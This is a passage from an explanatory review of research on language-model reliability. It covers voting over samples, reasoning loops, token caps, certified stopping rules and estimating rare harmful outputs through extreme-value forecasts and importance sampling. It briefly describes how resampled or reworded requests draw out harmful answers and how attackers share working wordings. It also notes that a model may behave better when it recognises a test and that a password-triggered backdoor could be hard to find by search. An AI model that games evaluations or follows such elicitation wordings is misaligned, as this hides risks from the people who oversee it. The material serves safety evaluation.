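The distinction is useful to anyone trying to fix an agent, and the test would take few resources to run. But the post gives no results, and the three kinds of failure are not all error-incoherence. An agent that never checks whether a database is in use before deleting it would fail the same way each time, which is bias.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

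Averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging ten answers from model B would cut its variance from 0.21 to 0.021 and leave its squared bias at 0.09, so its error-incoherence would fall from 70% to 19%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the 1/E rule with o4-mini on GPQA, using 320 answers per question and averaging up to 32 at a time.

In practice, people usually take the most common answer instead of an average. This would not help model A, but it works well for model B, because the right answer only has to be more common than any other. A majority vote over nine of model B's runs would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for a single run.

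Voting can also make results worse. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that as the number of votes grows, the winner converges on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. If a model gives the right answer in 40% of runs and the same wrong one in the other 60%, a vote over nine runs is right only 27% of the time. In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026), the right answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on 6.6% of problems.

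Voting can lower the chance of a right answer on many hard questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, collected 64 answers to each of 198 GPQA questions from two small models without reasoning training. Voting lowered that chance on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because voting helped a lot on a minority of questions. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that voting helped on easy questions and was neutral or harmful on hard ones.

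Reasoning models' wrong answers are more alike, which should make voting less useful, but the right answer is also in the minority on fewer questions. In Althoubi's tests the two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, a vote over eight runs removed about a quarter of the errors whether or not the models reasoned. Althoubi also tried seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, on eight models and five benchmarks, and none reliably beat a plain vote.

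For an agent, averaging works only if an action can be repeated or undone. Ten attempts at a science question take only computing time, but an agent cannot send ten versions of an email and keep the average. Hägele and colleagues consider averaging impractical for many real tasks for this reason. A partial solution is to collect several proposals before acting, or to let the agent work on a copy of the files and apply only the chosen result. This helps when the proposals are easy to compare, but not when the agent has to act to learn what to do next.

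A stable bias is easier to find by testing than a random error. If a model fails a prompt in every run, one run reveals the failure. If it fails in 1% of runs, testers need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, by the rule of three. But testers still have to choose a prompt that triggers the bias. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied the numbers in school arithmetic problems and found that failures clustered at particular values. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong in one of the problems. Testers can find such clusters by varying the inputs systematically, but they may miss them all if they try only a few values.

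Comparing a model's answer with a different model's can also reveal errors that repetition hides. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer in every sample. That figure comes from factual questions and older models, and the newer models in Humanity's First Exam often failed the same prompts, so a developer should measure the overlap again before relying on this comparison.

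## Predicting and limiting how long a model reasons

Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question and found that errors were less consistent in the longer runs. A run's length also determines its cost and how long the user waits, but it is hard to predict. An operator can stop the model after a set number of tokens, but the model then fails to answer, or answers incorrectly, some questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Several research groups have looked for ways to keep the number of these failures below a chosen level.

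### Why length is hard to foresee

*Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes reasoning as a random walk between statements. Most steps are easy and lead to another version of the same idea, while a few improbable steps lead to a new one. Progress on a problem can depend on finding one of these improbable steps. If a model has a 1% chance of finding it on each try, it needs 100 tries on average, but one run in ten finds it within about 10 tries, and one in ten still hasn't found it after 229. Runs on the same problem could therefore differ twentyfold in length. This example is based on a mathematical model of reasoning rather than on measurements.

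Length can vary just as much without any random draws. Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, studied this in William Gilpin's research group at the University of Texas at Austin. Their models do not write a reasoning trace. Each one holds its working state as a long list of numbers and passes it through the same network again and again until the answer stops changing. The main experiments used a different model for each task:

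- Equilibrium Reasoners on hard Sudoku puzzles
- Fixed-Point Reasoning Models on mazes
- Parcae, a small language model, on Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target
- the Tiny Recursive Model on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1

The researchers kept the model and the puzzle fixed, changed only the starting state, and counted how many passes the model needed. On easy puzzles, similar starting states needed similar numbers of passes. On hard puzzles, a map of the number of passes for each starting state was a fractal, with fine detail that remained as they zoomed in. Two almost identical starting states could reach the same solution after very different numbers of passes.

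Lai and colleagues call this transient chaos. Small differences grow, as they do in the 4x(1 − x) program described earlier, but they disappear once the model settles on its answer. The delays occur near saddle points, states that attract the model from most directions and repel it in a few. A ball rolling up to a mountain pass similarly slows near the top before it rolls off to one side. When the researchers converted the states near saddle points into answers, they found almost-correct solutions, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a maze route with a dead end.

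The model's ability to leave a wrong answer seems to cause the delays. The team trained another small model to solve systems of eight equations, each system with 6,561 possible answers. Early in training, the model usually moved smoothly to a nearby wrong answer and stayed there. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong answers became saddle points, which held the model only temporarily. Accuracy rose abruptly, and the fractal patterns appeared at the same time.

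The study describes these slowdowns as inevitable on hard problems for modern AI models in general, which goes further than its evidence because it tested no large model that reasons in text. Its overall statistics also leave out any map in which fewer than 90% of the starting states reached the model's final solution, so they cover only puzzles that the model solves consistently.

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) found a related sensitivity in language models that do write out their reasoning. They made tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt and ran the model without random sampling. The runs stayed close together for a while, then suddenly diverged. This makes it plausible that the length of a written trace is just as sensitive, but does not show that language models linger near almost-correct answers.

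### Reasoning that goes in circles

Some runs never reach an answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) collected 20 responses to each AIME problem from nine open reasoning models at each of several temperatures. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

Every model tested looped at low temperature. A model with 1.5 billion weights did so in 76% of its answers, and a 32-billion-weight model from the same family in 37%. Harder problems usually caused more loops. For example, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped at temperature zero in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest. Its developers had trained it on traces from a larger model, QwQ-32B, but it looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. A perfect copy would loop no more than the original,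 so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra loops to imperfect learning.

Suppose the training traces take the right next step 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. If the small model cannot distinguish the right step from four others, it splits the 70% evenly among the five, 14% each. Going back still has 30%, so greedy decoding goes back every time. The researchers produced such loops in small models they trained to find paths through a network of points.

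A model can also loop by repeating a mistake. OpenThinker3-1.5B did this on an AIME problem about how many arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 form a number divisible by 22. It made the same error in the test for divisibility by 11 several times, each time reaching a contradiction and starting again. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), a loop becomes harder to leave the longer the model has been in it.

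Choosing temperature zero to get repeatable answers makes loops more likely, so developers recommend a temperature well above zero, such as 0.5 to 0.7 for DeepSeek-R1. But a higher temperature does not give a model the knowledge it lacks, and in Pipis and colleagues' tests the small models still wrote much longer answers than their teacher.

Loops can also be hard to detect. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* includes a test of a very small Qwen3 model on 18 arithmetic problems, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The model reached the answer in 61% of runs at temperature 0.6 and 28% at 0.2. At 0.2, 13 of the 18 runs used up their tokens. The model kept rephrasing the same step, and no run at that temperature repeated itself exactly, so a program that looked for exact repetition would have missed all of these loops.

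### How a token cap changes the answers

A token cap is a hard bound that ends every loop, whatever its cause, but it can interrupt a model that was about to correct itself. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give the example of a word problem about two people's ages, whose answer is 109. Qwen3-32B reasoned about it for 1,060 tokens. The researchers cut copies of the trace at several points and made the model answer immediately:

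| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

A cap of 512 tokens would have saved half the reasoning, but a cap of 384 would have produced a wrong answer. The answer doesn't always settle so neatly. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that on multiple-choice and numerical questions, the provisional answer briefly changed and then changed back about three times per trace, so a cap can stop the model while its answer is temporarily different.

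A capped run can also end without an answer. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) measured how often this happened to Qwen3-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO and Omni-MATH. They also tried ending the reasoning early and having the model use the remaining tokens to write an answer ("forced" in the table).

| Problems | Token cap | Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
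|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | about 4,000 | Cap only | 7.6% | 0.4% | 92.0% |
| DAPO | about 4,000 | Forced | 28.6% | 10.6% | 60.8% |
| DAPO | about 8,000 | Cap only | 35.4% | 0.8% | 63.8% |
| DAPO | about 8,000 | Forced | 53.2% | 14.6% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | about 4,000 | Cap only | 10.0% | 1.7% | 88.3% |
| Omni-MATH | about 4,000 | Forced | 22.7% | 18.7% | 58.6% |
| Omni-MATH | about 8,000 | Cap only | 17.7% | 5.0% | 77.3% |
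| Omni-MATH | about 8,000 | Forced | 31.0% | 31.3% | 37.7% |

Forcing an answer produced more right answers in every case, but also many more wrong ones. An ordinary accuracy score would reflect only the benefit because missing and wrong answers both count as incorrect, even though the difference matters a lot to a user who might act on a wrong answer.

Penalising wrong answers in training did not solve the problem. Chen and Li trained the 8-billion-weight model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. If fewer than half of a model's answers to a problem are right, not answering gets a higher average reward than answering. Compared with a model they trained without the penalty, this one gave fewer wrong answers on DAPO (10.2% rather than 18.9%), but it also gave fewer right ones (29.4% rather than 41.4%), and more of its runs hit the cap (58.2% rather than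 36.1%).

### Two thresholds for stopping

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) stops each run according to its progress, rather than at a fixed cap that allows easy and hopeless problems the same number of tokens. After each paragraph of the reasoning trace, a program makes the model give a provisional answer and measures the model's confidence in it, for instance from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The program stops the run and accepts the answer if confidence reaches an upper threshold, and gives up on the problem if confidence is below a lower one. The lower threshold can rise as the run gets longer, so the model needs more confidence to continue.

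Each threshold has a loss, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the harm from stopping. The upper threshold can stop a run on a wrong answer, which counts as a loss of 1. The lower threshold can stop a run that would have succeeded. If it stops the run at step t out of a maximum of T, its loss is the share of steps from t onwards at which the answer would have been right:

Loss = (number of right answers from step t to step T) / (T − t + 1)

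For example, if the program gives up at step 6 of 10 and the model would have been right at steps 8, 9 and 10, the loss is 3/5, or 0.6.

To choose the thresholds, the researchers use a calibration set of problems with known answers. They let the model use its full budget on each problem and record every provisional answer, so they can calculate where any threshold would have stopped the run and what loss it would have caused. The average loss might be low by luck, so they add a margin. For a rule fixed beforehand, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of calibration problems:

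True average loss ≤ Measured average loss + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its expected value. The user sets a target error rate, and the method discards every threshold whose error bound exceeds it. It then picks the remaining threshold that wastes the fewest steps.

Suppose an operator fixes a stopping rule and then tests it on 500 calibration problems, and it stops on a wrong answer in 15 of them, a measured error rate of 3%. For a 95% bound, δ is 0.05 and the margin is √(2.996/1,000), or 5.5 percentage points, so the upper bound on the error rate is about 8.5%. The rule would meet a target of 10% but not one of 5%.

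An operator who tries many rules on the same problems and keeps the best needs a larger margin, because one of the rules may look good by chance. A simple correction is to divide δ by the number of rules. With 100 rules, this raises the margin to 8.7% and the bound to 11.7%. Wang and colleagues describe this correction but did not use it in their experiments. They assume that the error rate moves in only one direction as a threshold gets looser. Under that assumption, the smaller margin is enough for choosing one threshold, but not for also choosing among several measures of confidence, as their method does.

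In the experiments, thresholds set with the margin nevertheless kept error rates on unseen problems below the target. The researchers calibrated the thresholds for Qwen3-8B on 50 AIME problems, tested them on the other 961, and repeated this with 40 random splits. Without the margin, the error rate exceeded the target in many splits. Fifty problems are too few for strict targets, however, because a 95% bound then has a margin of 17 percentage points.

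Wang and colleagues plot accuracy against tokens but give no overall percentage for the savings. When the model could solve three-quarters of the problems, the upper threshold provided most of the savings. When it could solve only half or a quarter, its confidence never reached the upper threshold in many runs, and adding the lower threshold saved tokens at about the same accuracy.

### What the guarantee covers

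The guarantee covers the average error rate over problems drawn from the same source as the calibration set, not the error rate on any particular problem. If 90% of an operator's problems are easy, with an error rate of 2%, and the other 10% are hard, with an error rate of 32%, the average is 5%. The operator would meet a 5% target, but a user with a hard problem would have almost a one in three chance of getting a wrong answer. The 95% confidence means that at most one calibration set in 20 would make an unsafe rule look safe.

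The guarantee no longer applies if the kind of problem changes after calibration. When Wang and colleagues calibrated on problems with short reasoning traces and tested on problems with long ones, the lower threshold stopped too many runs that would have succeeded. The error rate stayed within the target when they moved between AIME and GPQA, but the theory did not guarantee this. The study covers only mathematics and science questions, because existing measures of confidence do not work well when the reasoning and answers are less structured.

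### A learned rule or the same budget for everyone

Dong and colleagues compared a learned stopping rule with a much simpler method, cutting every run at the same length. The rule is a small classifier that checks the provisional answer at up to 14 points in a run. It uses the model's confidence, whether the answer has changed, and how often the trace contains words such as "wait". The researchers certified both methods on calibration questions so that, with 95% confidence, at most 5% of all questions would be answered correctly with full reasoning but not with early stopping.

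This target does not limit the total error rate, because it counts only questions that the model would have got right with full reasoning. Qwen3-8B met the target on MMLU-Pro with the learned rule but still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. Its accuracy was 73.6%, compared with 75.7% with full reasoning.

Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the fixed budget saved an average of 20.5% of tokens and the learned rule 22.7%. The table shows five of the combinations. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems.

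| Benchmark and model | Saved by fixed budget | Saved by learned rule | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 50.6% | 96.8% | 93.9% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 25.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| GPQA, Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 19.2% | 63.0% | 62.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 19.2% | 82.3% | 79.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 30.2% | 23.9% | 60.4% | 58.7% |

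The fixed budget does well on MMLU-Pro because the models get many of its questions wrong even with full reasoning, so cutting those runs short loses no correct answers. It does badly on GPQA, where a tenth of the correct answers settle only after more than 5,800 tokens, so a budget that keeps those answers has to be long for every question. The ranking of the methods also changed at least once in 8 of the 15 combinations as the permitted loss rose from 5% to 20%.

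The choice of statistical test mattered even more. Dong and colleagues used an exact calculation for counts of successes and failures, which gives tighter bounds than Hoeffding's inequality. For 15 errors in 500 problems, the exact 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 4.6%, compared with 8.5% from Hoeffding's inequality. With no errors, certifying a 5% target takes 59 questions with the exact test and about 600 with Hoeffding's inequality. When they switched to Hoeffding's inequality, the learned rule's average saving fell from 22.7% to 0.9%.

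They also ran the certified rules on a working server, where the model generated new traces for the same questions. The learned rule stopped at the point predicted from the earlier traces in only 53% to 58% of requests, but the overall share of runs it stopped early was within five percentage points of the prediction. An operator can therefore forecast the total load much better than the length of a single run. Early stopping also shortened the long waits. On MMLU-Pro, nine out of ten requests finished within 139 seconds with full reasoning, 63 with the learned rule and 48 with the fixed budget.

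Neither method was safe to move to a new task without recalibration. Dong and colleagues calibrated each method on one benchmark and used it on another, in 44 pairings. Each method exceeded the 5% target in 18 of them, and the worst case lost 50.8% of the questions. Most failures occurred when the new task needed longer reasoning. Recalibrating on the new task brought the average loss below 5% in every pairing. But an operator may not notice that recalibration is necessary, because the answers users receive do not show what the model would have said with more time. To find out, the operator must let the model finish on a sample of questions with known answers.

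### Withholding doubtful answers

Chen and Li accept a fixed cap on reasoning length and train the model to finish within it, rewarding only right answers. The model then runs once, and a program either submits the model's answer to the user or withholds it.

The program decides whether to submit an answer based on how improbable the model's words were. A token's surprise is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 90% has a surprise of 0.1 and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6. The program averages the surprise of the most surprising tenth of the tokens written after the reasoning trace, including the explanation and the final answer, and submits the answer if the average is below a cutoff. Surprise can be high in the explanation even when it is low in the final answer. In one case, the model gave a wrong whole number a probability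 of almost 100%, but the surprise in its explanation was high enough for the program to withhold the answer.

With 300 calibration problems and a target of 6.5% wrong submissions, the cutoff is set so that at most 18 wrong answers get through. The expected rate of wrong submissions on a new problem is then at most 19/301, or 6.3%. The extra 1 in both numbers accounts for the new problem, which could also get a wrong answer.

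This guarantee is weaker than a 95% bound because it holds only on average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. Any one cutoff may therefore allow more errors than the target. In Chen and Li's tests, the measured error rate met the target in 28 of 36 settings. When they redivided the Omni-MATH problems 2,000 times for one model, the error rate averaged 6.3%, as the theory predicts.

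On Omni-MATH with a cap of about 4,000 tokens, the cutoff reduced the trained 8-billion-weight model's wrong submissions from 30.3% of problems to 5.8%, but it also reduced right ones from 29.3% to 16.7%. The target counts wrong submissions as a share of all problems, including those with no answer. Among submitted answers, about a quarter were still wrong (5.8 out of 22.5). Chen and Li also tried to certify the error rate among submitted answers at several limits. On Omni-MATH, they succeeded in only 3 of 72 attempts, all three with a lenient limit of 30%.

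## Estimating how often rare harmful outputs occur

A stopping rule that keeps wrong answers below 5% may be good enough for mathematics problems, but some outputs are so harmful that one in a million would be too many. Examples include usable instructions for a chemical weapon, or an agent's command that deletes a company's records. A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries before release, after which users send it billions. If each query independently has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful output, a million queries will produce one on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000, or 63%. A test of 1,000 queries would produce no harmful outputs 99.9% of the time. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate above one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million queries without a harmful output.

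Researchers have tried to use far fewer samples to estimate how often rare harmful outputs occur. Some extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a test. Others deliberately make the rare output more common, then correct the estimate for the increase.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

One answer shows only whether a query produced the harmful behaviour that time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that an answer sampled from the model shows the behaviour. If p₁ is the elicitation probability of the first query, p₂ that of the second, and so on, the chance that n queries produce at least one harmful answer is

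1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A few risky queries can account for nearly all of the chance that a model produces at least one harmful output. Suppose 999 queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a harmful output, and one more has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one harmful output across all 1,000 queries is 5.1%, compared with 0.1% without the risky query.

A deployment with 100 times as many queries as the test will probably include some that are riskier than any in the test. To forecast how much riskier, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows. The team assumes that one of them, the Gumbel pattern, applies to this score:

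Score = −ln(−ln p)

The score that one query in n exceeds then rises linearly with the logarithm of n. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies the probability's exponent by the same factor, which is two-thirds in the invented example below.

| Number of queries, n | Elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6, or one in a million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10^−4, or 0.01% | Measured |
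| 10,000 | 10^−2.67, or 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.78, or 1.7% | Forecast |

The team fits the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. They justify the Gumbel pattern by analogy with the steady trends researchers have found in model training, so the pattern is still an assumption they have to check against data.

### How close the forecasts came

For the main check, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. The harmful behaviour was writing one particular sentence that revealed useful information. A single pass through a tested model gives the exact probability of a fixed sentence, so the check needed no sampling, but that probability excludes every other wording of the same information.

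The team used a small set of queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a large one. When they went from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all combinations of sizes, including evaluation sets of only 100 queries, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts outside the factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average (both averages are on a logarithmic scale). A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores where the Gumbel method fits a line to the top ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low, and therefore falsely reassuring, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

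Jones and colleagues ran a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key term. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability in sets of up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Reusing the highest probability from the evaluation set would have been off by a factor of three. When no evaluation query had an elicitation probability above 50% but one in the larger set did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

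The team tested whether the forecasts could help choose between two models for writing attack queries, a cheap one that could write many and an expensive one that could write fewer but better ones. The forecasts picked the more effective option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often better. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by a factor of more than 100.

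These results support forecasts over two or three orders of magnitude, the largest range Jones and colleagues tested. A forecast from a thousand queries to a billion spans six orders. They expect the line to continue, but checking it would take billions of queries. A small error in the slope causes a larger forecast error the further the line is extended. The slope depends on ten points, so a different evaluation set could give a noticeably different forecast.

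### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, counted harmful answers however they were worded. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, and left out jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. They gave each request to five small open models, once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. Another model judged the answers. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

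| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would have appeared equally safe in a test with one answer per request. With more samples, Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request, it had given harmful answers to more requests.

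The 74% is the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer when each was answered 10,000 times, so it is of little use for predicting what happens when someone asks once. It is more relevant to an attacker who can send the same request thousands of times and automatically pick out the answers that comply.

The judge's mistakes also matter more as the number of samples grows. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 answers to a request that the model always refuses is again 63%. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, but they do not report how often theirs flags harmless answers, so false alarms could account for some of the rise in the table. They are unlikely to account for most of it, because the same judge found harmful answers from Olmo-3-7B to only 17.9% of requests. The judge can also miss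 harmful answers, which would make the true figures higher.

### Making a rare answer common and correcting for it

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and it still finds nothing if the probability is well below one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, a standard statistical method. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and count each harmful answer according to how much less likely it was under the original. With k sampled answers, the estimate is

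Estimated probability = (1/k) × sum of [h(x) × p(x)/q(x)]

Here x is an answer, h(x) is 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 if not, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original model and the altered model, respectively, would write it. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the answer's weight. Anyone with access to both models can calculate it by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens under each model, then dividing the first product by the second.

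Suppose a model can respond to a request only with harmful answer A, harmful answer B, or a refusal. The table compares a well-chosen altered model with a badly chosen one.

| Response | Original model | Good altered model | Weight | Bad altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.02% | 10% | 0.002 | 49.9% | 0.0004 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.08% | 40% | 0.002 | 0.1% | 0.8 |
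| Refusal | 99.9% | 50% | Not counted | 50% | Not counted |

The true probability of a harmful answer is 0.1%. A hundred samples from the original model would contain no harmful answers about 90% of the time. A hundred samples from the good altered model would contain about 50 harmful answers, each with a weight of 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/100, or 0.1%.

The bad altered model also gives about 50 harmful answers in a hundred, but nearly all of them are answer A. About 90% of the time, answer B doesn't appear, and the estimate is 0.02%, a fifth of the true rate. If B appears once, its large weight raises the estimate to about 0.8%, eight times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average, but a single estimate will usually be too low, with no sign that anything is missing.

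The altered model therefore has to produce the behaviour more often while keeping the harmful answers in roughly their original proportions. Angell and colleagues adjusted each model's internal state so that it refused less often, kept the altered model close to the original, and chose the settings that should give the least variable estimates.

Importance sampling matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, on both harmful and harmless requests. On the harmless requests, the team estimated how often a model flatters the user or makes up facts. The method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Its advantage was larger for rarer behaviours, where a developer would most need it.

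The check covers only events that direct sampling can find. It excluded requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer, and that many samples give only a rough estimate of even a one-in-a-thousand rate. Some of the team's estimates are as low as five in a trillion. Such an estimate could be right, or the altered model could have failed to produce harmful answers in the main way the original would.

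### How much the wording matters

Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. The table shows the results for one request, which asks how best to spread xenophobic attitudes.

| Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 rewordings |
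|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

The highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to be too high, but direct sampling confirmed the effect. The team sampled 100 answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 100 requests, and got at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the riskiest rewordings. A few rewordings changed the meaning of the request. In one original, the user wants to trick a shop into giving a refund, but the rewording leaves out the trick and asks for help to proceed legally.

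An estimate for one wording is therefore nearly useless for predicting what happens when users ask the same thing in their own words. An estimate over many wordings can be more useful. If F(t) is the share of evaluation queries whose probability of a harmful answer is at most t, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds t is

1 − F(t)^n

For example, if 1% of the evaluation queries have a probability above 10%, the chance that 100 new ones include at least one such query is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Angell and colleagues calculated F from 30% of the 7,725 reworded queries, and the formula gave accurate predictions for the other 70%. This was an easy test, since a random split puts rewordings of nearly every request into both groups. The formula also gives a chance of zero for any threshold above the probability of the riskiest evaluation query. The Gumbel fit can extrapolate beyond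 that query, but it assumes the shape of the tail. The two methods could be combined by using importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues found would take too much compute to sample.

Both forecasts assume that users' queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation queries. Developers can approximate that distribution with past queries or queries from a small trial release, but people who want harmful answers look for wordings that work and share them. If 1,000 people copied the wording that gave Llama-3.1-8B a 28% chance of a harmful answer, about 280 of them would get one on the first try, however rare such wordings were in the evaluation set. The forecasts would also be too low if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

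### Rarer events in simpler settings

Checking an estimate of one in a billion requires an event whose true frequency is known, and researchers have so far done this only with simple events and small models. Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center set up the first such benchmark for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Their models had one, two or four layers and used greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the input. Each method had to estimate how often a random input, such as a string of Spanish words, would make the model choose a particular token next. They found the true probabilities by running 4.3 billion inputs, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

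Importance sampling here means searching for inputs that produce a target token and then reweighting them. A second method doesn't need to find any such input. It records the model's internal state on each input in a sample, splits every state into two parts, and combines each first part with each second part. From 65,000 inputs this gives over four billion artificial states, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be. In tests, importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods did better than direct sampling.

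Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't require finding an input that produces the rare output, because such a search sometimes cannot succeed. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can reverse. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. A model that misbehaved only after a secret password would be similarly hard to catch by searching.

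Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark and found that the importance sampling methods often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero, because no sampled input produced those tokens. Wu and Hilton had dealt with zeros by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities before scoring them. That adjustment can't be made in practice, where the true probabilities are unknown.

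Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into more likely steps. A one-in-a-billion event, for instance, can be the last of nine steps, each with an easily measured one-in-ten chance given the one before. The method starts from typical internal states, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. It was the most accurate, or tied for the most accurate, when errors in either direction counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's method of recombining states scored best because it tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule, for example, gives a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release would have good reason to prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

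In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare events that arise from randomness in the output. They train the altered model instead of adjusting its internal state, rewarding it for moving towards the event and penalising it for moving away from the original model. In most of their tests, the event was a chosen word appearing anywhere in the output, because they could calculate its true probability even at one in a billion. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, they needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time. Direct sampling would have needed about 92 million. Including the computation used to train the altered model, their method needed about 1/950 as much computation as direct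 sampling.

The efficiency gain was much smaller for more complicated events. When three chosen words had to appear in any order, the method was 11 times more efficient than direct sampling for the rarest combination, but less efficient for the four more common ones. Training also requires a signal that rises as the model gets closer to the event. For a single word, the signal is the word's probability. For an agent that deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command, but they have not tested this on an agent.

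In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) describe the field as still in its infancy. Their method takes random steps from one complete output to another, favouring outputs closer to the rare event. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on the events they were studying, with slightly more computation than their own method used, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

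### Reweighting over long reasoning traces

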